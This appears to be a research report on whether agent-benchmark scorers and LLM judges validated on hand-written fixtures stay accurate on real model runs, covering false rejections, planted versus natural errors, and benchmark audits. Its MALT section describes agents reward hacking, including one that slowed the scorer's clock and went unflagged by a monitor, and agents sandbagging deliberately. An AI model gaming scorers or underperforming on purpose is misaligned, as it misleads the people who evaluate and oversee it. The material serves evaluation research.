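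Both can happen in the refund benchmark. The developers didn't think of an agent that pays $30 and then $4, so their tests are incomplete. They could also misunderstand the task. Suppose the shop waives the restocking fee on broken goods, and the customer writes that the kettle arrived broken. If the developers overlooked the waiver, their rule would still require $34 and their reference solution would still pay it. The fixture they labelled "wrong amount", which pays $40, would be the only one of the four with the correct refund, and the scorer would still agree with every label.

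*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a restaurant's payment software. Dubray built the software with Claude models and tested it against the project's own imitation of the payment company's server. When the software accidentally sends a payment request twice, it needs to find the original payment's identifier in the server's reply. It looked in a particular field, which the imitation server included. A single duplicate request to the payment company's own test server showed that the real reply has no such field, so the software's main procedure for recovering from duplicate requests could never have run on a real reply. More tests against the imitation server would not have revealed this, because the software and the imitation shared the mistake.

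Most of the numerical evidence on shared authorship comes from AI agents that test their own programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) looked at failed submissions on engineering calculations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one task about vibrations in solid objects, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared attempts at the same stage of the same programming tasks. The attempts passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed, a difference of only five percentage points.

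These studies examined AI-written programs rather than human-written scorers, so their figures don't carry over directly to a person who writes a scorer and its fixtures. They are most relevant when a model writes both. Using several models may not fully solve the problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by language models often had the same underlying faults even when they failed on different inputs, and that the faults were concentrated in particular models.

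Having a second author write the tests seems to help. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests from a model that started without the first agent's working notes or tests caught more of the faults than the first agent's own tests did. The original programs were correct, so in this experiment the first agent's tests were weak because they were incomplete, not because it had misread the specification. Switching to a model from a different company brought no further improvement. A few of the new tests required incorrect behaviour.

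*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) makes a comparison closer to that between fixtures from a scorer's author and fixtures from somebody else. AI agents wrote programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks meant to raise an alarm if the game stopped behaving as the program assumed. When the researchers changed the game in nine ways they had devised themselves, the checks missed 39% of the resulting failures. They missed 59% when the changes came from separate sessions without access to the programs. The gap is in the direction one would expect if people who know a system tend to think of tests it can pass, but it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 35% to 80%.

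Real use can reveal gaps that the test writers didn't think of. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote standard software tools and tested the new versions against the specification. When the researchers used the agents' version of the build tool make on real software, they found several missing features that the tests had not detected. Fixing these took about another week. A benchmark's first model runs can likewise reveal gaps in its scorer that hand-written examples missed.

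### Fixtures as unit tests

A developer could object that this is too much to expect of fixtures. Programmers write unit tests, which run code on small inputs with known answers, to catch coding mistakes. They don't use them to estimate how often a program will fail in use, and a benchmark's fixtures could have the same modest purpose.

Fixtures are worth writing because they catch mistakes in a scorer within seconds, before anyone has paid for a model run. For example, the refund scorer might search the wrong part of the log, or treat the text "34" and the number 34 as different.

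Fixtures are also sufficient when only a coding mistake could make the verdict wrong. This requires a rule that fully determines what counts as correct, whoever produced the run. BFCL comes close, because its scorer compares a function call with a written specification. Zhang and colleagues gave the scorer five prepared submissions for each of 400 entries, and all 2,000 verdicts were as expected. They concluded that the scorer recognises valid calls. They did not conclude that a valid call will work when executed, so their claim is narrow enough to need little more than unit tests.

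The defence fails when authors use the same result to support a claim about agents. ComtradeBench's scorer correctly compared two record counts, and MedAgentBench's grader correctly checked the orders, but in each case the rule did not fully capture what it means to do the task well. A unit test checks the code against the rule. The fixtures exposed these two faults because somebody had labelled them by how well the task was done rather than by the rule.

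The comparison to unit tests is even weaker for an LLM judge. A judge has no explicit rule in code for an author to test, and it might pass a fixture once and fail it the next time. When Ghafouri asked the six judges to mark a tenth of the trajectories again, 93.4% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Careful developers treat fixtures as a first step. In the final version of *GameEngineBench*, every reference solution passes its tests in all 220 executions. But the developers reached that version only after examining failures in preliminary runs by the same agents they later ranked, and revising the tests and instructions.

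Authors who haven't compared their scorer's verdicts with labelled model runs can disclose this. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) marks results as "scorer-unvalidated" when it has no evidence that the scorer is accurate. One of its own scorers, which uses ten text patterns to decide whether a model has refused a request, gets this label because nobody had checked its verdicts against human ones.

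## What happens when the same scorer is tried on both kinds of trajectory?

A direct test of transfer needs one scorer, a set of hand-written trajectories, and a set of agent runs whose labels don't come from that scorer. Very few studies have all three. Mohammadi's support-desk study comes closest, with the same judges scoring both scripted trajectories and runs by a real agent.

### Five scorers on 400 scripted trajectories

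An agent at the simulated support desk handles refund requests under a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility before moving any money, and then either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case. The test set has 100 clean trajectories from a fixed six-step script that follows this procedure, and the 300 that Mohammadi made by injecting faults, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

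Five scorers marked all 400 trajectories:

- The rule checker applies eight fixed rules, such as no refund without an eligibility check.
- The reply-only judge, the model Qwen2.5-14B, sees only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.
- The step-checking judge is the same model, but it sees the whole trajectory and has a prompt telling it to check every step.
- The voting judge takes the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge.
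- The small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, has the same prompt and input as the step-checking judge.

The table shows the share of trajectories that each scorer marked as failing. It leaves out the voting judge, which cost three times as much as the step-checking judge and did no better.

| Trajectories | Does the fault change the reply? | Rule checker | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge | Small judge |
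|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second order look-up in place of the policy | no | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy look-up for an invented product | no | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refund without an eligibility check | no | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | no | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping before the case is resolved | yes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Invented promise in the reply | yes | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% |
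| All 300 faulty trajectories | | 67% | 61% | 86% | 99% |
| The 100 clean trajectories | | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The small judge failed every clean trajectory, yet it had the highest sensitivity (also called recall) of the five scorers because it also failed 99% of the faulty ones. The problem doesn't show in the F1 score either, which combines sensitivity with precision. The small judge's F1 was 0.85 and the rule checker's was 0.80, but a scorer that fails everything gets 0.86 when three-quarters of the trajectories are faulty.

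The reply-only judge's results are misleading in a less obvious way. For four of the six kinds of fault, the final reply is exactly the same as in the clean trajectory, so the judge can't detect the fault. It still marked between 34% and 76% of these faulty trajectories as failures, and a developer who looked only at sensitivity would conclude that it was fairly good at catching wrong refunds.

### Paired discrimination

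Mohammadi's solution is to compare each faulty trajectory with the clean one it came from. Paired discrimination, written Δ, is the share of faulty trajectories that a scorer fails minus the share of their clean originals that it fails. For *n* pairs, this is:

Δ = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which the scorer fails only the faulty trajectory, and *c* is the number in which it fails only the clean one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and one that can't tell the two apart gets about 0, even if it fails many of the faulty trajectories.

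The reply-only judge graded both the faulty trajectory and its clean original in 251 pairs. It failed only the faulty one in 43 pairs and only the clean one in 2, so Δ was (43 − 2) ÷ 251, or 0.16. This difference came entirely from the two kinds of fault that change the reply. Δ was exactly 0 for the other four kinds.

A simpler correction would be to subtract the 33% of clean trajectories that the judge failed from the 61% of faulty ones it failed. That gives 0.28, which is too high, mainly because the faults weren't spread evenly over the types of case. The judge failed 23 of the 34 clean trajectories that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the item was non-refundable, the refund window had expired or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts could occur only where a refund was due. The judge's high sensitivity to those faults therefore came from its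 tendency to fail replies in such cases, whether or not anything was wrong.

By this measure the step-checking judge does best, at 0.83, followed by the voting judge at 0.81, the rule checker at 0.60 and the small judge at −0.01.

Pairing doesn't solve the problem of fixtures that are too alike. Mohammadi used four fixed sentences for the invented promises. The step-checking judge caught the one about an apology voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 trajectories. If the voucher sentence had been the only one in the set, Δ for this kind of fault would have been 1.

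A fixture result for an LLM judge also applies only to the exact set-up tested. When Mohammadi let the judge see every step but told it to assess only the reply, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69 on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. A newer version of the software that runs the model cut the reply-only judge's sensitivity to those faults to 20–26%, although the model and the prompt's content stayed the same. Its Δ remained 0, so the pairing gave the right answer both times.

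### The same desk with a real agent

Mohammadi then ran Qwen2.5-14B as the agent on 60 cases, under the same written procedure. The rule checker and a check of the final outcome labelled 13 runs as faulty and passed the other 47. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, and 10 of them concerned orders that the shop had already refunded. The scripted set had given six kinds of fault equal weight, so its mix of faults was very different from the agent's.

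The rule checker can't recognise an unnecessary look-up or an invented promise, so there may be more faulty runs than the 13 labelled. The labels also can't be used to measure the checker's own accuracy on the agent's runs, because the checker helped to produce them.

One further rule was tested on both kinds of trajectory. The original checker had missed all 50 trajectories that looked up the order a second time instead of the policy, so Mohammadi wrote a rule that requires the script's steps in the script's order. On the scripted trajectories, this rule caught all 50 of those faults and failed none of the 100 clean runs. On the agent's runs, it failed 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed, although the outcome was correct in all 27.

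Whether those 27 verdicts were mistakes depends on why the rule failed each run:

| What the agent did | Runs | Was the order rule wrong to fail them? |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeated calls, in most cases escalating more than once | 10 | Yes, under the written procedure |
| Escalated without an eligibility check | 17 | Unclear, but probably not |

The procedure doesn't forbid repeated calls. A shop may well dislike receiving the same escalation twice, but a scorer can't fairly fail an agent for that unless the shop has said so.

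The 17 runs without an eligibility check are harder to judge. The procedure requires the check before the agent moves money, and an escalation doesn't move any. However, in the request at the start of each case, the agent is told to confirm eligibility and then either issue a refund or escalate. Read literally, this means the agent skipped a required step, though an agent that had read the order and the policy arguably already knew the customer wasn't eligible. Mohammadi reports the 17 runs without ruling on them, but given the wording of the request, they look more like real but harmless lapses than scoring errors.

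If they were lapses, the order rule wrongly failed 10 of 30 correct runs, or 33%. If they were acceptable, it wrongly failed 27 of 47, or 57%. Both rates are far above the 0 of 100 on scripted trajectories.

If the first reading is right, the original checker wrongly accepted 17 runs. It had caught all 50 scripted trajectories with a skipped eligibility check, but in all 50 the agent went on to pay a refund, and none contained an escalation without a check. Under either reading, a rule that had made no errors on the relevant scripted trajectories gave the wrong verdict on 17 of the agent's runs.

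The 100 clean trajectories couldn't have revealed any of this. They covered different customers, products and amounts, but one script produced them all, and it makes each call once and in the same order. They therefore test a rule about the order of calls little better than one or two fixtures would. Mohammadi points out that the order rule fits the scripted set because it copies the script. A looser version of the rule that allows extra calls no longer fails the 10 runs with only repeated calls, though it still fails the other 17.

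The LLM judges also did worse on the agent's runs. Mohammadi tested them on those runs with the newer software. With it, the step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 scripted early stops (compared with 48 before) but only 6 of the agent's 13. In all 7 that it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The scripted early stops were easy to spot because the reply always said that the agent was still looking into the matter.

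The same judge failed none of the 141 clean scripted trajectories but failed 4 of the 47 agent runs that the checker had passed. Each of those 4 contained a repeated call. The judge's verdicts matched the labels on 49 of the 60 agent runs, barely better than the 47 matches that a scorer passing every run would get. The reply-only judge caught more of the early stops, 11 out of 13, but also failed 18 of the 47 runs the checker had passed.

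The judge caught 6 of 13, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 19% to 75%. The real uncertainty is greater because most of the 13 runs came from one type of case. The same model was also both agent and judge, so it may have scored its own mistakes more leniently. Even so, the drop from 88% to 46% is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Planted and natural errors in one test set

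Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, report a larger comparison on a related task, finding the step where a run first went wrong. One of their test sets, AFTraj, contains 108 failures with a planted error, 55 failures in which the agent made the error itself, and 169 runs without an error. A judge sees each run one step at a time and isn't told whether the run failed. After each step, it either reports no error so far or names a faulty step, and the first step it names counts as its answer. Xu and Gao compared two trained classifiers with four language models given only instructions.

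| Method | Planted errors located | Natural errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier reading Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| Trained classifier reading the words of one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% |

Both trained classifiers did about 46 percentage points worse on natural errors than on planted ones. None of the untrained models had a comparable drop, and the two Qwen models did more than 20 points better on natural errors. Results on planted errors would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge for natural ones, because the most accurate method on planted errors ranked fifth out of six on natural errors, while Qwen3-8B went from fifth to first.

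Part of this difference comes from the tasks. Every failed coding run in the set has a planted error, while most of the natural errors come from tool-use tasks. Among the 68 tool-use runs, the classifiers' gaps shrink to 12.5 and 8.5 points, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The classifiers' training data also contained about twice as many planted errors as natural ones.

An experiment by Xu and Gao suggests more strongly that the wording of planted errors contains clues that natural errors lack. Using 468 failures by tool-using agents, they trained one classifier on the words of each step and another only on features such as the step's position and length. On planted errors, the classifier trained on words was 64.2% accurate, compared with 44.6% for the other. On natural errors it had no advantage, with 58.1% accuracy compared with 63.1%.

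Judges trained on planted errors can learn to spot side effects of the planting instead of learning to check the agent's work. In a set of 311 text-game runs, planting the error also cut off the agent's written reasoning after the faulty step. Language models fine-tuned on these runs located the error at least 99.7% of the time, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9.

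Mohammadi's fault injection also had a side effect of this kind. In 75 of the scripted trajectories, the agent refunds the full price but the reply still states the correct, lower amount, because the injection left the script's original reply in place. That mismatch gives a judge an extra clue that was absent from the real agent's 20 replies about refunds, where the stated amount always matched the amount paid. The clue probably didn't explain the judge's success, because the judge also caught every skipped check in the trajectories without a mismatch.

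### Prompted misbehaviour in MALT

Some developers get examples of misbehaviour by instructing a model to misbehave. The resulting trajectories are part fixture and part model run, because a model takes the steps but the developers choose the fault in advance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a collection of them called MALT in October 2025. It has 10,919 trajectories by 21 models on software and research tasks. It focuses on reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the task's constraints, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms.

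METR used MALT to test monitors, which are LLM judges that rate how suspicious a trajectory is from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the AUC described earlier, here the chance that a misbehaving run gets a higher rating than a benign one.

The two scores come from very different kinds of examples. The 103 examples of reward hacking are all natural, meaning nobody told the agent to cheat. Most of the sandbagging examples are from 1,505 prompted runs, in which METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext, imitate a weaker model and so on. MALT also contains 44 natural runs with related labels, such as giving up early, but no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging.

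With this mixture, the overall score for sandbagging reveals almost nothing about the natural runs. Suppose that all 44 count as sandbagging examples. They would be 2.8% of the total, and since every misbehaving run has equal weight in the AUROC:

0.91 = 0.972 × (AUROC on prompted runs) + 0.028 × (AUROC on natural runs)

If the monitor did no better than chance on the natural runs (an AUROC of 0.5), an AUROC of 0.92 on the prompted runs would still give it 0.91 overall.

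Prompted sandbagging may also be easier to detect. The instructed agents often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task. METR had another model edit out these references, but the edited reasoning could still contain a plain statement that the agent wanted to sabotage the task. The monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the reasoning from them, while their results for reward hacking hardly changed. An agent that sandbagged without instructions might not write down its intention. METR says the prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism.

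The prompted runs and the benign runs also come from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted runs but none of the 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs, 988 of which came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. METR's monitors weren't trained on MALT, so they can't have learned to recognise the model. But a difference in writing style could still shift the monitors' ratings, and the data can't separate that effect from the effect of the sandbagging.

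The scores of 0.96 for natural misbehaviour and 0.91 for prompted misbehaviour don't show that natural misbehaviour is easier to detect, because the two groups contain different behaviours and the monitor was given different prompts. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, but METR found that prompting models to reward hack didn't work well. Only one label appears in both groups, with 268 prompted runs and 15 natural ones. It marks runs in which the agent reasons about what kind of task it has, for example whether it is a test. METR doesn't give separate scores for these runs.

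Even the score on natural reward hacking may be too high. METR found the reward-hacking runs through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the set probably misses cheating that left no such signs. In one blatant case, an agent slowed down the clock that the scorer used to time its program, and a monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion rating of 0.

### Studies that stop short of a comparison

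Other studies have some of the parts needed for a comparison. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) uses 8,993 model-written tasks, each with Python functions that check whether a response is a reward hack. A language model wrote labelled test responses for each task, and the researchers dropped tasks whose function results differed from the labels too often. Contractors then reviewed the functions for 50 of the remaining tasks. In 7 of the 50, at least one function would misclassify plausible responses, and another 30 had minor faults affecting rarer responses.

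So passing a test on prepared responses didn't guarantee a sound scorer. But the contractors found these faults by reading the code, and the study doesn't report how accurately the functions scored responses that models produced. The tasks also require a single list of commands, so an agent never has to react to a tool's result.

*SynthTools* (2025), which simulates software tools for training agents, reports a more favourable result. Its developers refined an LLM judge on hand-written edge cases until it reliably caught each type of error, then tested it on 698 simulated tool responses. The judge was right on 680 of them (97%) and rejected no valid responses. This suggests that a judge tuned on hand-written cases can work well on a narrow task. The result is weak evidence about whole agent runs, though, because each check covers one tool call and one response, and the developers had deliberately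 mismatched some of the pairs.

Studies more often have results on model runs but none on prepared trajectories. For example, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared rule-based detectors with human readings of agent runs, but did not compare the detectors' results on those runs with their results on prepared trajectories.

The direct evidence on pass/fail scorers therefore consists of 60 runs by one model at one simulated support desk, and the evidence on locating errors consists of 55 natural failures. The main obstacle to getting more evidence is labelling. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) used 184 real runs in which people had marked the decisive error, and described this dataset as the only academic one of its kind. It added more data by planting errors in other runs.

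Researchers don't always check that planted faults are realistic. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, relies partly on planted faults and lists the standards they should meet. One is that human annotators confirm the planted step is a real fault. The benchmark's own assessment marks that standard "not met".

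## When do scorers reject work that is correct?

The order rule in Mohammadi's study rejected at least 10 correct runs because it copied the script's sequence of calls. Many false rejections start in a similar way, when someone writes a scorer to recognise one reference solution and the scorer then requires incidental features of that solution that the task does not require.

### How a detail becomes a requirement

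Suppose the refund developers keep their rule about the eligibility check but replace the rule about the amount with a simpler test. They run the reference solution, save a copy of the shop's database, and have the scorer fail any run whose final database differs from that copy. Each refund record has a free-text field for the reason, which the reference solution happens to fill with "kettle return, less fee". An agent that makes the check, pays $34 and writes "customer returned kettle" now fails because its reason is worded differently.

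The new scorer still gives the right verdict on all four fixtures. The reference solution matches its own saved database, the $40 refund and the empty run don't, and the fourth fails the rule about the eligibility check. The only fixture with correct work is the reference solution, whose database the developers copied. Adding more fixtures with incorrect work wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scorer would fail those too.

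Small details can add up. Suppose a scorer checks *k* details that the task leaves open, and a correct run matches detail *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, independently of the others. Then:

specificity = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ

If a scorer checks five details, and correct runs match each one independently 95% of the time, its specificity is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The reference solution matches all five automatically, so testing the scorer on that solution alone would give a specificity of 100%.

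### Security tests tied to one fix

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in security tests for code. Each task starts from a real software project whose maintainers fixed a security hole. The researchers remove the affected feature, and an agent must rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention the hole. The scorer is the set of tests the maintainers added with their fix.

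The scorers in *AuraForge* had a small, documented fixture test. The researchers ran the scorers on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the project to confirm that they could tell the two apart. They then scored 2,450 working agent-written solutions to 347 tasks. The scorers rejected 106 of the 635 secure solutions, or 16.7% (95% interval 12.0% to 22.0%). *AuraForge* calls these rejections false positives.

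In Keras, a library for building neural networks, loading a saved model from a stranger could run code hidden in the file. The maintainers' fix refuses such a file with an error that includes the words "arbitrary code execution", and their test checks for those words. One agent solution refuses the file with a different message, and another loads it through a restricted reader that can't run hidden code. Both solutions fail the test, even though the planted code never ran when the researchers attacked them.

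Another case involves markdownify, which converts web pages to a simple text format. A heading tag with a very high level, such as h9999999, made it produce millions of characters. The maintainers' fix treats any level above 6 as level 6, and their test requires this behavior. Four agent solutions treat the tag as ordinary text instead, and all four fail the test even though they also keep the output short.

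Wang and colleagues sorted the 106 false rejections by cause:

| What the failing test required | False rejections |
|---|---|
| The exact form of a correct result | 34 |
| One particular safe response where another would do | 20 |
| The wording or type of an error | 7 |
| A helper function that only the original fix contains | 7 |
| Protection against a related weakness outside the task | 9 |
| Other, such as an unreliable test or several causes at once | 29 |

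The first four rows, which account for 68 of the 106, are details of the original fix that the task did not specify. Rejections were also concentrated in particular tasks. The maintainers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one.

The researchers also had AI agents write a second set of tests for each task, which attempt the attack and check whether it works. Wang and colleagues accepted these tests only if they, like the maintainers' tests, rejected the vulnerable version and passed the fixed one. The new tests rejected 18 of the 635 secure solutions, or 2.8%. Both sets therefore get a perfect result on a fixture test with one faulty and one correct program, although the maintainers' tests reject correct work six times as often. Despite rejecting more secure solutions, the maintainers' tests didn't catch more vulnerable code. They rejected 98.3%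 of it, compared with 98.6% for the new tests.

Both false-rejection rates could be too low. The researchers investigated a solution only when the two sets of tests disagreed on it, and otherwise took the shared verdict as correct. A secure solution that both sets rejected would therefore count as vulnerable. If 5% of the 1,760 solutions that both sets rejected were secure, the rates would be about 27% for the maintainers' tests and 15% for the new ones.

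The maintainers wanted to protect their own code from later mistakes, and checking an exact error message is a reasonable way to do that. The same check becomes a fault when a benchmark uses it to score code by someone who didn't know about the message.

### Names and features missing from the task description

SWE-bench tasks also reuse a project's own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks as a more reliable measure of coding ability. Its scorers had passed more checks than most. Each task's tests include some that fail on the original code and pass with the real fix, so each scorer has one faulty fixture (the original code) and one reference solution (the fix). Three software developers also reviewed each task to confirm that the description was clear and the tests were fair.

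Even so, many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. OpenAI calls these tests "narrow". In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix without such a function fails as soon as the tests load.
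- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. OpenAI calls these "wide". In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the real fix dealt with three separate problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the research group's runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's audit counted faulty tasks rather than rejected solutions, so it doesn't show how often a correct fix failed.

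Requirements of this kind can also favour a model trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. An equally good programmer who had never seen that release would probably have failed the tests.

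The author can fix such a fault by no longer checking the detail or by stating it in the instructions. Anthropic recommends making everything the scorer checks clear from the task description. Its example is a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location.

### Mistakes in the reference itself

A scorer can also reject correct work because its reference is wrong. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded such faults while building a benchmark of 23 tasks. In ten tasks, an agent repairs scientific software that no longer runs. In the other thirteen, it builds a working program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a written specification.

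The developers documented two kinds of fixture test. They ran their reference implementations through the scorers, and they ran every task without an agent to confirm that the untouched starting files fail. They later found 28 faults in the scorers, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

The reference implementations couldn't expose many of these faults because the scorers shared their assumptions. In a task involving foreign currency, the reference multiplied amounts by a factor that the specification never defined. Its output matched the expected answers because the same program had generated them. The developers noticed the problem only when three models produced identical figures that contradicted the reference. In an industrial-control task, three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle earlier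 than the reference's, and an example in the specification showed that the models' timing was right.

Agreement between models doesn't always mean that the reference is wrong. In one drawing task, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, but the reference was correct. The program that produced it had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself and then measured the area. The scoring code measured the shape without the repair, so the scoring code needed correcting rather than the reference.

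Some of the numerical tasks required more accuracy than the method in their specification could give. Liu and colleagues solved each case by that method and found four error limits it couldn't meet, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would have failed. Anthropic describes a similar fault in some of METR's tasks, whose instructions were to reach a stated score, although the scorer passed only agents that exceeded it. Agents that ignored the stated goal and aimed higher did better than agents that followed it.

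False rejections are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. Liu and colleagues tested whether Opus 5 does better when it reasons for longer, using a computer-aided design task they chose partly because the model had scored 29 out of 31 and seemed to have room to improve. It scored 29 at all five reasoning settings. Faults in the scorer had caused both lost points, and after the repair the model scored 31 at every setting.

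The 24 false rejections and two false acceptances are counts of faults, and one fault might affect a single run or hundreds, so the counts don't show that false rejections are twelve times as common. Developers are also more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass, so they probably find a larger share of the false rejections than of the false acceptances.

### Web and desktop benchmarks

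In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) avoided that bias by having experts label both passed and failed runs. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks and compared the experts' labels with the results of the benchmarks' own rules. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44.1% of the runs that experts judged successful.

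The study measures how well the rules identify success, so its recall is the share of successful runs that the rules passed, which this report calls specificity. The rules rejected the other 44.1% of successful runs. Precision is the share of passed runs that were successful. For every 100 successful runs, the two figures imply 44 false rejections and about 11 false acceptances. False rejections were still more common, but by four to one rather than twelve to one.

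Some of these errors came from exact matching. One task on WebArena, a set of working copies of common kinds of website, was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The scorer marked this answer wrong because it accepted only the park's name.

One might expect a strict scorer to lower every agent's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking intact. On WebArena, it didn't:

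| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 points |

GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL under the experts' labels but lower under the rules. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 runs, so this reversal could be chance, although the two agents' order also reversed on WorkArena++, a benchmark of office workflows. A second expert who labelled one agent's WebArena runs agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so the experts' labels aren't perfect, but the disagreement is much too small to explain a 44% rejection rate.

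In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, 93 of them from Lù and colleagues' collection, and had language models and people judge whether the agent was at fault. They found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). That figure includes both scorer errors and broken tasks, which the agent had no fair chance of completing.

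| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Scorer errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
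| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Only the 16 scorer errors, 10.7% of the total, are false rejections in the sense used here. When a task is broken, the scorer is right that the agent didn't do what it was instructed to do, but the failure doesn't show how capable the agent is. For example, one OSWorld task is to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that has no battery, and some AssistantBench runs ended at a page where visitors had to prove they were human.

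The results for individual benchmarks are imprecise. WebArena's scorer made 5 errors in 23 runs, so its true error rate could be from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's scorer checks particular records and fields in the software. Dong and colleagues found no errors in 24 of its runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 12%. This result may not extend to WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software. Lù and colleagues' experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded in 18.4% of its WorkArena++ runs, while the rule-based scorer passed only 4.6%.

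The audit's 10.7% is the share of fail verdicts that were wrong, and the earlier 44.1% is the share of successful runs that were failed, so the two figures are compatible. Suppose agents succeed in 300 of 1,000 runs. At the rates that Lù and colleagues measured, the rules would fail 132 of the successful runs and about 668 of the unsuccessful ones. Only 16.5% of the fail verdicts would then be wrong, even though the rules would reject 44% of the successful runs.

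Both studies compare scorers with people's judgements of model runs, and both find that scorers often reject correct work on these benchmarks. Neither compares these results with results on hand-written examples, so the studies don't show whether scorers are less accurate on model runs.

### More errors among the failures as agents improve

A scorer's precision falls when faults are rare, so its fail verdicts become less reliable as agents improve. If agents truly succeed in a share *p* of runs, and the scorer rejects a share *f* of correct runs but makes no false acceptances, then:

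share of fail verdicts that are wrong = *fp* ÷ (1 − *p* + *fp*)

For a scorer that rejects 10% of correct runs, this gives:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of fail verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |

A developer who reads a few dozen failed runs by a weak agent might find no scorer errors, then find many when a stronger agent attempts the same tasks.

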